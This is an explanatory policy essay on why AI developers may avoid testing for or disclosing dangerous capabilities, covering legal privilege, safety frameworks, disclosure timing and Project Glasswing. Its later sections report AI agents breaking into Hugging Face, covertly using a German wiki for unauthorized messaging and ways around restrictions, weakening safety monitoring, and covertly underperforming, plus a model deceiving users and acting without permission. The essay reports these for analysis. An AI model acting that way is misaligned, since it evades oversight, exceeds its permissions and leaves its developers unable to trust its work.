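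The best evidence of the damage comes from cybersecurity. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with lawyers and people who work in security, risk and insurance. Some of the lawyers said they tried to stop risk assessments from highlighting glaring vulnerabilities, for example with red labels, according to the FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. The interviews are good evidence that fear of lawsuits changes what companies write down, but they don't show how many assessments companies skipped altogether or whether AI developers behave the same way.

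Schwarcz and colleagues propose a privilege for a company's response to a cyberattack, which the company would keep even if it shared the information. According to Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022), the privilege would not cover security measures taken before the attack. The same rule for AI would protect an investigation after a model had caused harm, but not tests before its release. The Sedona Conference, a legal research group, has proposed a broader but qualified privilege for cybersecurity information, along with a rule that would let companies share it with the government without exposing it to other legal opponents. JD Supra's *Evaluating Stand-Alone Privilege for Cybersecurity Info* asks whether cybersecurity information deserves special treatment, since companies face similar uncertainty about many other kinds of information.

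Casper and colleagues argue for more exposure, because a company has a reason to manage risks well if courts and the public can examine its records. They want governments to require risk assessments and other documentation, and they want courts to be able to compare a company's records with its competitors'. They agree that without such a requirement, companies will tend to suppress written evidence of danger. Much of the disagreement about privilege therefore depends on whether the company has a duty to test.

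In an example with two hypothetical companies, the smaller has $500 million in assets, and its victims have a one-in-ten chance of proving their case. A bad test result on file would raise that chance to one in two and increase the company's expected loss from a dangerous model from $50 million to $250 million. The company would then spend $100 million on safeguards, so testing would leave it $5 million worse off on average. If the law keeps the record out of court, the company has no reason to act on a bad result, and the test is worth nothing to anyone.

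The larger company can pay more, but expects victims to prove only 5% of the harm, or $500 million. Its safeguards fail one time in five. If it can keep a bad result out of court, it will buy the safeguards, and the test is worth $30 million to it. But if the record would raise its damages to $3 billion when the safeguards fail, the test is worth −$20 million, and the company won't run it.

| Rule | Society's gain, smaller company | Society's gain, larger company |
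|---|---|---|
| Courts can use records, testing is optional | $0 | $0 |
| Records are protected, testing is optional | $0 | $790 million |
| Courts can use records, testing is compulsory | $990 million | $790 million |

Protecting test records helps when a company would act on what it found but avoids testing because the records could be used against it. If that risk is the company's only reason to act, protection doesn't help, and the best option is to require testing and keep the records usable as evidence, provided that the regulator can tell a rigorous test from a weak one. Where no government is ready to require testing, some protection for companies that test voluntarily could still be an improvement.

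Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest three ways for legislators to stop penalizing companies for knowing about their risks. Legislators could require companies to investigate and document risks, count doing so as evidence of reasonable care, or replace negligence with strict liability for certain risks. Giving companies credit for testing is probably the easiest to pass, but a company might run an easy test to get the credit and then ignore the result. Strict liability removes the advantage of ignorance only to the extent that the company can pay damages and victims can prove their case.

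Other proposals would give companies some immunity in return for meeting safety standards. One was California's SB 813, which was backed by the nonprofit Fathom and would have relied on independent testing panels, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). Immunity would make developers less afraid of a bad test result, but it would also reduce the share of the harm that they bear. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that companies would stop improving their practices once they had met the standard. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, also opposes blanket immunity in exchange for certification.

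### Thresholds in safety frameworks

A company can also commit itself to restrictions that a dangerous finding would trigger. Under the framework described in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. In August 2026, OpenAI decided that its Astra model might have reached Critical in cybersecurity. After this assessment and the Hugging Face break-in, it paused one kind of training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold and suspended many research projects until they could meet a stricter security standard, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

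Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied that the company might have to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of the policy, said in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that there had been "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions as a result. Karnofsky wanted to drop the old rules, so he had a reason to emphasize their faults, but his account of the problem is unusually direct for someone inside a developer.

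A severe commitment can discourage testing even at a fairly responsible company. In the base example, the test was worth $40 million to the developer that bore 5% of the harm. If its framework required a $1 billion pause after a bad result, instead of $100 million of safeguards, the test would be worth −$50 million to it.

In February 2026, Anthropic removed the implied commitment to pause. It now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, which assess the overall danger from its models and explain its decisions to proceed. Karnofsky expects people to write more honestly when a conclusion doesn't automatically trigger a drastic response. That is plausible, but a frank report protects people only if someone acts on it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, though they prefer honesty about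 this to a promise the company wouldn't keep. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports the harsher view that a company has shown a weakness in self-governance if it can't trust its own measurements when a pause depends on them.

Developers can also change thresholds as models approach them. Anthropic's older policy had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model had reached it, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 dropped that threshold and kept a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) changed the wording again, so that a model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive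 cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research.

OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework in 2025, and by August 2026 it was rewriting the whole document as its models approached or reached the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). These changes don't prove that either company was avoiding an unwelcome result, since early thresholds were often vague and companies learn which ones matter. OpenAI also later rated two models Critical, which would be unlikely if it were only changing the thresholds to avoid reaching them. But outsiders can't easily tell a better definition from a more convenient one when the company writes the rule, runs the test and decides when to revise both.

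The most useful protection in current frameworks is the requirement to apply safeguards when a company cannot rule out a danger. Anthropic (2026) says it activated stronger safeguards in May 2025 because its tests for biological risks were inconclusive. According to Karnofsky, nine months later it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. OpenAI used similar reasoning when it said it could not rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra.

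Requiring a developer to buy safeguards unless it shows that its model is safe reverses the incentive to stay ignorant. If safeguards cost $100 million, a perfect test is worth $90 million to the developer that bears 0.5% of the harm. But the rule doesn't encourage strong elicitation, because a test that wrongly clears every dangerous model would be worth even more to the developer, at $95 million. It would never buy safeguards and would expect to lose only $5 million from the harm.

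Outside reviewers could check the elicitation. A third party reviews Anthropic's compliance with the main procedures every year, and in some cases Anthropic's board must approve a Risk Report. Under Version 3.4, Anthropic plans outside review of the reports once a model crosses the automated-research threshold. But Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed it, which gives the company considerable control over when that review becomes necessary. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an internal advisory group may review the company's safety decisions, and a board committee oversees them. These arrangements make it harder for one manager to hide a result, but much of the evidence still comes from the companies themselves.

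### Reasons to test anyway

Insurers could encourage testing by charging more to developers that can't show good tests. Kierans and colleagues cite research in the nuclear industry, based partly on interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that thorough safety records can reduce a company's liability and make insurance easier to get. But after an accident, the insurer may have to pay the victims, so it too benefits if its client's files contain little evidence of negligence. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says that insurers and their clients sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers for this reason. Insurers also cap what they will pay, and it was unclear in 2024 whether the leading developers had such coverage.

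Business customers want models they can trust on their own systems. In the fall of 2026, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it deceived users more often than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without permission. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model would not have been good for users. Customers would soon have noticed these faults, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to look for them. Customer demand gives developers much less reason to test for weapons-related abilities.

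Customers and partners can also find a problem that the developer missed or dismissed. Mowshowitz's *AI #173* recounts that in June 2026 the US government forced two Anthropic models offline over a jailbreak that Amazon had reported to it. Mowshowitz thought other models could do most of what the jailbreak showed. Such episodes make it riskier for developers to stay ignorant of what their models can do, since someone else may test the models first. The episodes may also make developers more nervous about recording ambiguous results.

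Employees can make it awkward for a company to skip a test that everyone expects. Anthropic lets staff report possible violations of its policy anonymously and gives many of them unredacted Risk Reports. Karnofsky describes colleagues objecting to a change in safeguards because the company would have to explain it in its next report. Such pressure works best for published commitments, because few people will object to the absence of a test that nobody has proposed.

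A developer also has a more selfish reason to measure hacking abilities, because it has to know what a model can do to contain it during training. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI cut off live internet access for the systems that train its most advanced models, and it now has teams of its strongest models try to escape. A company that elicited those abilities weakly would get a score that was too low and base its own security measures on it. It faces no comparable danger if it underestimates how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

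## When sharing a finding causes harm

In the earlier $10 billion example, a test was worth $990 million to society because people used the result to prevent harm. But attackers and rival developers can also use a finding. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm. Whether a dangerous-capability finding does more harm than good depends largely on who receives it and when.

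### What attackers can learn

A finding may contain a result, a method or both. An attacker learns from AISI's result on Zero Energy that an attack is worth trying. Knowing the method (the route the model took and the flaws it used) would save the attacker much more work.

The result alone is also less useful to defenders. A hospital that knows only that such attacks have become cheap can speed up its general security work, but it can't repair a flaw nobody has described to it. More detail helps both attackers and defenders, so whether sharing it does more harm than good depends on which side can act first.

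Suppose a flaw in hospital software would let attackers cause $10 million of harm a week. Hospitals need ten weeks to repair it, and attackers need two weeks to build an attack from a published description. If the finder publishes everything at once, attackers have eight weeks to exploit the flaw and cause $80 million of harm. If the finder says nothing and attackers discover the flaw themselves, the hospitals learn about it from the first attack and lose $100 million during the ten weeks of repair. Silence therefore causes less expected harm than immediate publication if the chance that attackers discover the flaw is below 80%. Telling the hospitals privately and publishing ten weeks later is better than either, as long as nobody leaks the details and attackers don't find the flaw in the meantime.

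*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main positions in security researchers' long debate over whether to disclose software flaws. In 2005, Eric Rescorla found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing flaws made software much better, and questioned whether the benefit outweighed the exposure that followed. His doubt is most persuasive when attackers would probably never have found the flaw. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) showed that a deadline for publication can make a software company patch sooner, so the best policy is to set a deadline rather than publish immediately or keep the flaw secret permanently. The industry settled on 90 days, with a possible extension of 30. Choi, Fershtman and Gandal (2010) took into account that a patch protects only the users who install it, while disclosure helps attackers work out what the flaw was. Canann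 (2019) found that disclosure helps only if enough users still install patches and attackers can find new flaws so easily that they would attack anyway.

Landolt and colleagues argue that AI lets many people find the same flaw independently and cheaply, and that it cuts the time needed to turn a patch into a working attack from days or weeks to hours. If so, silence and a 90-day deadline both offer less protection than they did. They suggest that developers could restore the defenders' advantage by giving them new models before anyone else.

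### A head start for defenders

*The Oracle's Gambit* models a developer that chooses how long to keep a new AI model from attackers. It can release the model to everyone at once, give it to defenders first, or withhold it from both sides. A defender must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and then wait about nine weeks for users to install it. An attacker must either find the flaw and build an attack or work backward from a shipped patch. Each side attempts one step a week, and a better model makes each attempt more likely to succeed.

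Nobody has measured these success rates, so Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate them from benchmark results. For Claude Mythos Preview, the estimated weekly chance of finding a flaw was 31%, which implies an average wait of 1/0.31, or 3.2 weeks. The averages below add up the waits for a single flaw and exclude attacks built from patches.

| Model used by defender | Model used by attacker | Attack ready | Patch shipped |
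|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 39.3 weeks | 34.7 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

When attackers and defenders have equal access, better models speed up both but help attackers more, partly because the panel thought Mythos Preview had improved most at building attacks. In the full model, moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and leaves total harm almost unchanged. Giving defenders Mythos Preview 24 weeks early reduces harm by about a quarter compared with releasing it to everyone at the same time. When Landolt and colleagues varied the panel's estimates, some head start was the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair of models.

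Landolt and colleagues had no data on what delay costs a developer and chose a cost at which a limited head start would be best, so the 24 weeks should not be taken as a recommendation. Their model also assumes that the developer counts all of the defenders' losses as its own. The head start prevents 3.5 units of harm and costs the developer 1.2. A developer that bore only 5% of the harm would gain less than 0.2 from the head start, and would want a much shorter one or none. The model also leaves out competing developers, who could end the head start by releasing something similar.

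Delaying publication of a software flaw works because it gives someone time to patch the flaw. If a test shows that a model could help make a biological weapon, the developer can add safeguards to the model, but no software update can protect people from the pathogen. A published recipe could help attackers for years, so the argument for sharing the method widely after 90 days is much weaker.

### What rivals can learn

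A finding can also do harm by leading other developers to cut their safety work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster.

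A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. Teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ, so when μ is high, capability usually matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues compared three conditions. Teams know nobody's capability, including their own, or only their own, or everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

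| Enmity | μ | Know nobody's | Know only own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

If teams know only their own capability, weak teams take the most risk. A weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too, which becomes unlikely as μ rises. If teams know everyone's capability, the danger comes from close races. The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, so with an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, it accepts a 70% chance of disaster. Publishing capabilities is therefore more dangerous than keeping them private when enmity or μ is high, but can be safer when both are low.

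Complete ignorance is never worse than the other conditions in this model, but that is a poor argument against testing for dangerous capabilities, because the teams in the model already know how to make their AI safe and choose only how much safety to give up. A real developer may need to test its AI to find out which safeguards it requires.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two countries:

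chance that country 1 wins = exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

Here k is a country's capability minus its safety, and m is how decisive the race is. A country with a lead of 0.1 in k has a 52% chance of winning if m is 1 and a 73% chance if m is 10. Cutting safety to gain a small lead therefore makes more sense when the race is more decisive.

Learning a rival's capability can raise or lower safety. Two countries that discover they are far apart compete less, because the weaker one has little hope of catching up and the stronger one can be careful without much risk of losing its lead. If they discover they are close, they cut safety sharply. In the main example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9, the first effect is larger when m is below about 6, so public information is safer in that range and private information is safer above it. They expect m to be low early in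 a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and to rise near the end.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. The launch of Sputnik illustrates the opposite danger. It showed the United States that a close rival had got ahead, and the Americans hurried to launch their own satellite four months later. Both cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they are weak evidence that it is right. Still, the missile case suggests that boasts nobody can check may be worse than either saying nothing or providing proof.

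Dangerous-capability findings probably reveal less about the AI race than these theoretical models suggest. Developers publish benchmark scores when they launch a model, so withholding its hacking score would do little to hide who is ahead. Rivals learn more from a finding about an unreleased model.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) paired online participants in a simulated AI race, where they repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The safe choice moved a player forward one step. The unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but it raised the chance that a player who won or tied would lose everything, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Neither preregistered hypothesis held up. Participants were about as reckless with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%, and their general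 attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

Among the 338 participants, the clearest other pattern was imitation. When two players were level, one who had just played safe had nearly twice the odds of choosing the unsafe option next if the opponent had just chosen it. The evidence that falling behind encourages unsafe choices is weaker. After both had played safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter in one analysis (p = 0.048), but the effect was smaller and not statistically significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction.

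Everyone in the experiment could see both players' progress, so the results can't show whether hiding it would have made the players more careful. But if developers imitate each other's recklessness, evidence of each other's caution may also reassure them. That would be a reason to publish the safeguards along with the capability.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic faced these questions in April 2026, when it found that Claude Mythos Preview could discover and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It decided against a general release and started Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organizations that maintain important software. The first partners included Apple, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Google, which is also a rival AI developer. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describe who received what.

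| Recipient | What Anthropic shared |
|---|---|
| About 50 organizations from April, with about 150 more announced in June | Access to the model |
| Maintainers of open-source software | Details of flaws in their own code |
| US officials | Discussions of the model's offensive and defensive abilities |
| The public | Overall results, details of some patched flaws, and hashes of unpatched ones |

A hash is a short code computed from a text. Nobody can recover the text from the code, but once Anthropic publishes the text, anyone can check that the two match. Hirshleifer noticed that people with secret information struggle to prove they have it, and a hash partly solves this problem. It shows that Anthropic had written a description of the flaw by a certain date, but not that the flaw was serious.

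Partners found flaws much faster than before. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 in one version of Firefox. By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026). Much of this work is invisible to outsiders because companies often patch their own products quietly.

The open-source part of the project has better records. These are the figures for November 2, from Anthropic (2026) and KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026):

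| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 629 |

Some maintainers asked for unchecked reports, so not every reported flaw went through the checking stage. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only the 217 fixes recorded in Anthropic's public ledger. KIberblick explains that the larger figure includes patches from maintainers who never replied to Anthropic's report. Even by the larger figure, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

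Fixes were scarce partly because the head-start model wrongly assumes that every defender has the new system and can immediately use what it finds. In practice, people had to check the reports and write the patches, often as volunteers, and by May some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. The programmers behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they did not describe real vulnerabilities. Landolt and colleagues found that the speed of writing and testing patches affected the harm more than any of the attacker's abilities did. This suggests that Anthropic could have made the head start more useful by spending more on repairs. It gave $4 million to open-source security groups, compared with up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

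The records also bear on Rescorla's doubt. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that 18 flaws had already been patched when Anthropic reported them. By November, the ledger listed more than 1,600 duplicates. Some of these may not come from outside discoveries, but the pattern fits the view that other people are increasingly likely to find a flaw that its discoverer keeps quiet.

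Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic overstated the danger. But successful early warnings would also lead to few attacks, so the figure can't show which explanation is right.

VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, also wondered whether the project was an "overhyped marketing campaign." Restricting the model had commercial benefits. The announcement advertised Anthropic's technical lead, and many of the partners were large companies that might become regular customers. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Some partners sell security services, so early access may have given them an advantage over smaller competitors.

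These commercial benefits don't show that the danger was invented. AISI's independent tests found that Mythos Preview could do things no earlier model had done, and Anthropic gave up general sales of its strongest model. The benefits may even help explain why a developer that bears only a small part of the harm would offer defenders a head start. But a developer that profits from restricting access may also do so for too long. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days but set no date for wider access, which it tied to better safeguards. In October, it opened a program with three tiers of access for vetted security professionals.

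### Releasing a finding in stages

Releasing a finding in stages can provide early warning while reducing the risk of helping attackers. The developer would first give the full details to the few people who can fix the problem or check the claim, including a government body that accepts confidential reports. The developer would give the public the conclusions at the same time or soon afterward, and announce a date for publishing the rest.

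The first group to receive a finding should be small because any recipient might leak it. If each organization independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 22% with 50 recipients and 63% with 200. A company that makes hospital software needs to know exactly where the flaw is, but the thousands of hospitals that use the software mostly need the patch and a warning to install it quickly.

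The public conclusions should include the model's score, the test conditions, what the developer has done about the danger, and what defenders should do. A developer could usually publish all of this without helping attackers much, but might need to be vaguer if the result itself pointed to an unexpected way of making a weapon.

The right date to publish a finding depends on how quickly defenders can act. Anthropic's policy for software flaws is to publish after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes first. It would be reckless to set a fixed date for publishing a biological recipe or opening general access to a dangerous model. In those cases, the developer could instead have a deadline to explain publicly why it still needs to withhold the recipe or model, after someone outside the company has reviewed its reasons.

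Outside review matters because a developer can withhold an embarrassing result by claiming that publishing it would help attackers, or overstate a danger to attract attention. In Garrity's sample, Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. An outside reviewer with access to the full finding needs to judge whether the danger is real and whether it justifies each omission.

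Danger can justify withholding a method or the location of an unrepaired flaw, but it seldom justifies withholding the fact that a test took place or the model's score. If developers could cite danger and say nothing more, outsiders couldn't tell which were protecting the public and which were protecting themselves. In the earlier example with 100 developers, 21 could hide bad results because outsiders couldn't distinguish them from the 50 that hadn't tested. The 21 could hide just as easily among 50 developers with a good reason for silence, if that reason were equally common among safe and dangerous models. Publishing every model's score would prevent this, even if the methods stayed secret.

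## What developers have tested, published and withheld

If the theory is right, developers will publish results that outsiders expect to see and admit to problems that outsiders already know of, but say less about everything else. Much of the record from 2024 to 2026 fits this, with some exceptions. OpenAI in particular has published findings that embarrassed it and that outsiders would have struggled to discover.

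### Tests with and without safeguards

A developer can test a model with its safeguards (or "mitigations") off, with them on, or both ways. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that either result alone can mislead. If a model can help make a biological weapon but reliably refuses to, its developer might safely offer it through a website, but anyone who downloaded the model could remove the refusals. A model that agrees to help but doesn't know how is harmless for now, though the developer should get refusals working before training a more capable one.

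Bowen and colleagues looked at what six developers had published about the dangerous capabilities of their models, nearly all of them from 2024.

| Developer and model | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Detailed results | Detailed results |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Whether the model crossed thresholds | Nothing |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | Nothing | Results, but no refusal rates |
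| Meta, Llama 3.1 (biological and chemical weapons) | One sentence that doesn't say which version Meta tested | The same sentence |
| Alibaba, Qwen | Nothing | A brief check on topics such as fraud |
| DeepSeek, V3 | Nothing | Nothing |

Google left out the number that was more likely to alarm people. That number was also more relevant for some customers, who could easily remove Gemini 1.5's safeguards by retraining it on Google's cloud service with any data they liked. Google's choice is consistent with preferring the more flattering test, but that motive can't fully explain what the companies published, because Anthropic did the opposite and published only results from a version that seldom refused. The companies may have disagreed about what the tests were for.

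Anthropic chose to report thresholds instead of scores, which fits DeMarzo and colleagues' prediction that sellers will favor pass/fail tests. Bowen and colleagues would accept this as a public minimum, as long as a government body receives the full methods and results.

In the 2025 survey, outside testers had mostly seen only the version of a model with safeguards on. Practice at the leading developers has since improved. For OpenAI's GPT-6 models, readers can see both AISI's results from tests with safeguards off and OpenAI's own figures for how often the models refused requests under attack.

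### Results without reasons

A published score is of limited use if the developer doesn't explain what it implies. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of the four biology tests it reported. OpenAI still concluded that o3 was below its threshold, and did not say what result would have led it to conclude otherwise. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro's knowledge of biological and similar weapons, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 generally did better on three simulated networks than an earlier model, which had solved two, but did not report how many Opus 4 had solved.

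Readers couldn't tell how close these models were to the thresholds. The scores themselves could also be much too low:

- On one set of Meta's hacking tests, other researchers raised the score from 5% to 100% with better elicitation.
- Google DeepMind scored about 0.15 on a test of AI research when it counted a single attempt, and about 0.72 when it later recalculated the score to allow several.
- Anthropic got 0.21 from one Claude model on a set of research tasks and 0.24 from its successor. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already got 0.51 from the older one.

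Critics picked these examples because they were bad, so they don't show how common weak elicitation was. They also don't show that anyone wanted a low score. Google DeepMind corrected its own figure, and Meta's model did not turn out to be dangerous even with the higher score. But in each case, readers of the original number could not have known it was too low.

Critics have continued to complain about missing reasons for safety conclusions since the models of 2025. In November 2026, Google DeepMind concluded in its safety reports on two Gemini 4 models that the models were "highly unlikely" to cause severe harm. Westover and Kaufman, writing for Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, replied that the reports did not demonstrate this.

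A broader measure of openness is also discouraging. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored companies out of 100 on what they disclosed about their models. The average was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier, although the questions and the companies had both changed. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The index covers training data and computing power, among other things, as well as risk, so IBM's score is weak evidence of how hard it looks for dangerous capabilities. The more relevant finding is that only four of 13 companies reported risk tests at release.

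Developers have published some reports after releasing the model, or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, Google's name for a system card, about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card the following month. These delays are hard to justify as protection against attackers, who already had access to the models.

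Outsiders can partly fill such a gap once a model is on sale. The security company SplxAI ran more than 1,000 simulated cases and reported that GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to wander off topic and permit misuse, according to CyberScoop. In the same year, Anthropic published tests of OpenAI's public models, and OpenAI tested Anthropic's. Outsiders run tests like these after release, usually with at least some safeguards on, and they can't test a model that the developer never sells.

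### When the developer knew and when the public learned

The cases with the best-documented dates are incidents of AI misbehavior at OpenAI, some of which are also evidence of dangerous capabilities. According to Nolan (2026), *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, no US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, though the EU's AI Act may have required it to report serious ones to regulators.

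| Case | Developer knew | Public learned | Who revealed it | Legal duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro test results | Unknown | April 2025, three weeks after release | Google | None |
| GPT-4.1 test results | Unknown | No system card | – | None |
| Hugging Face break-in | July 20, 2026 | July 16 (the break-in) and July 21 (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Possibly in the EU |
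| Early signs before the break-in | Late May | August 26 | OpenAI | Possibly in the EU |
| Agents using a German wiki | Apparently June 21 | September 4 | Outside researchers and Reuters | Possibly in the EU |
| First six misalignment reports | During the previous six months | September 16 | OpenAI | Probably none |
| Offline agent reaching a public chatbot | September 20 | September 25 | OpenAI | Possibly in the EU |
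| GPT-6.1 Astra's test failures | By late September | September 28 | OpenAI | Probably none |
| Agents weakening safety monitoring | October 3 and 6 (the incidents) | October 20 | OpenAI | Probably none |
| Covert underperformance by GPT-6 Astra | August 20 | November 4 | OpenAI | Probably none |

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, two days after a security alert led its staff to the agents' activity and one day after they connected it to Hugging Face. But Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and might have traced it to OpenAI by itself, so the quick disclosure is weak evidence of what OpenAI would have done if nobody else had noticed.

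After the first announcement, executives at other AI companies pressed for details. By July 24, OpenAI had promised a technical report, though that day's statement gave no date for it (Fortune, 2026). The 37-page report appeared on August 26. In a summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admitted that in late May an internal team had seen an agent using an unauthorized message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. The people who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not know what that team had seen. OpenAI also wrote that its usual monitoring system, which reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, was not running on these tests, and that it would otherwise have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

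These admissions made OpenAI look careless and led to headlines such as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI could probably have left some of them out. It had asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate only the events between July 7 and 13, according to Fortune (2026), so the warning signs from May fell outside their review. OpenAI also redacted some quantitative details from their report to protect its intellectual property, as METR (2026) noted. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, so nobody outside the company could have tested it.

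OpenAI's gain from its candor is less clear. Other developers could use the report to check their own systems, which mostly benefits them. But OpenAI was under pressure from Congress and its peers, and a report with little detail might have brought tougher questions. OpenAI also knew that other people had some of the information.

### The German wiki

Nine days later, outside researchers revealed that they had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on an almost abandoned German wiki for programmers. The agents were swapping answers to test questions and ways around OpenAI's restrictions. The report had not mentioned this activity. The researchers, who included members of the nonprofit Nightingale, had gone looking for other traces of agents on the internet after the Hugging Face news. According to Willison, they asked Kimi K3, a Chinese model, what kinds of website an agent might be able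 to write to even if it was only allowed to request pages, and one of its answers was early wikis.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the agents first wrote to the wiki on May 24. On June 21, visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing it the way a person would, and the edits stopped the next day. This strongly suggests that somebody at OpenAI knew by then, but OpenAI has not said when it found out. It confirmed the episode only after Reuters published the story.

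OpenAI explained that it had treated misalignment, meaning behavior its developers didn't intend, as a research topic to cover in system cards. It had treated the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident, for which the standard procedure included telling the public. OpenAI considered the wiki activity similar to behavior it had already described in its safety notes for GPT-5.6, and pointed out that the industry had no standard for reporting such activity.

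Posting on an open wiki is closer to spam than to hacking, and a large company can easily misclassify a problem without anyone deciding to hide it. But a general description in a system card was no use to the people who ran the wiki, whose operator spent hours cleaning up. Satter and Seetharaman report in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that the man who hosts the site said on September 9 that OpenAI still had not been in touch. The finding also had value for any developer that lets its models read the web, because it showed that agents could use permission to read as a way to write. OpenAI would have gained little by telling either group, and would have risked the publicity it later got anyway.

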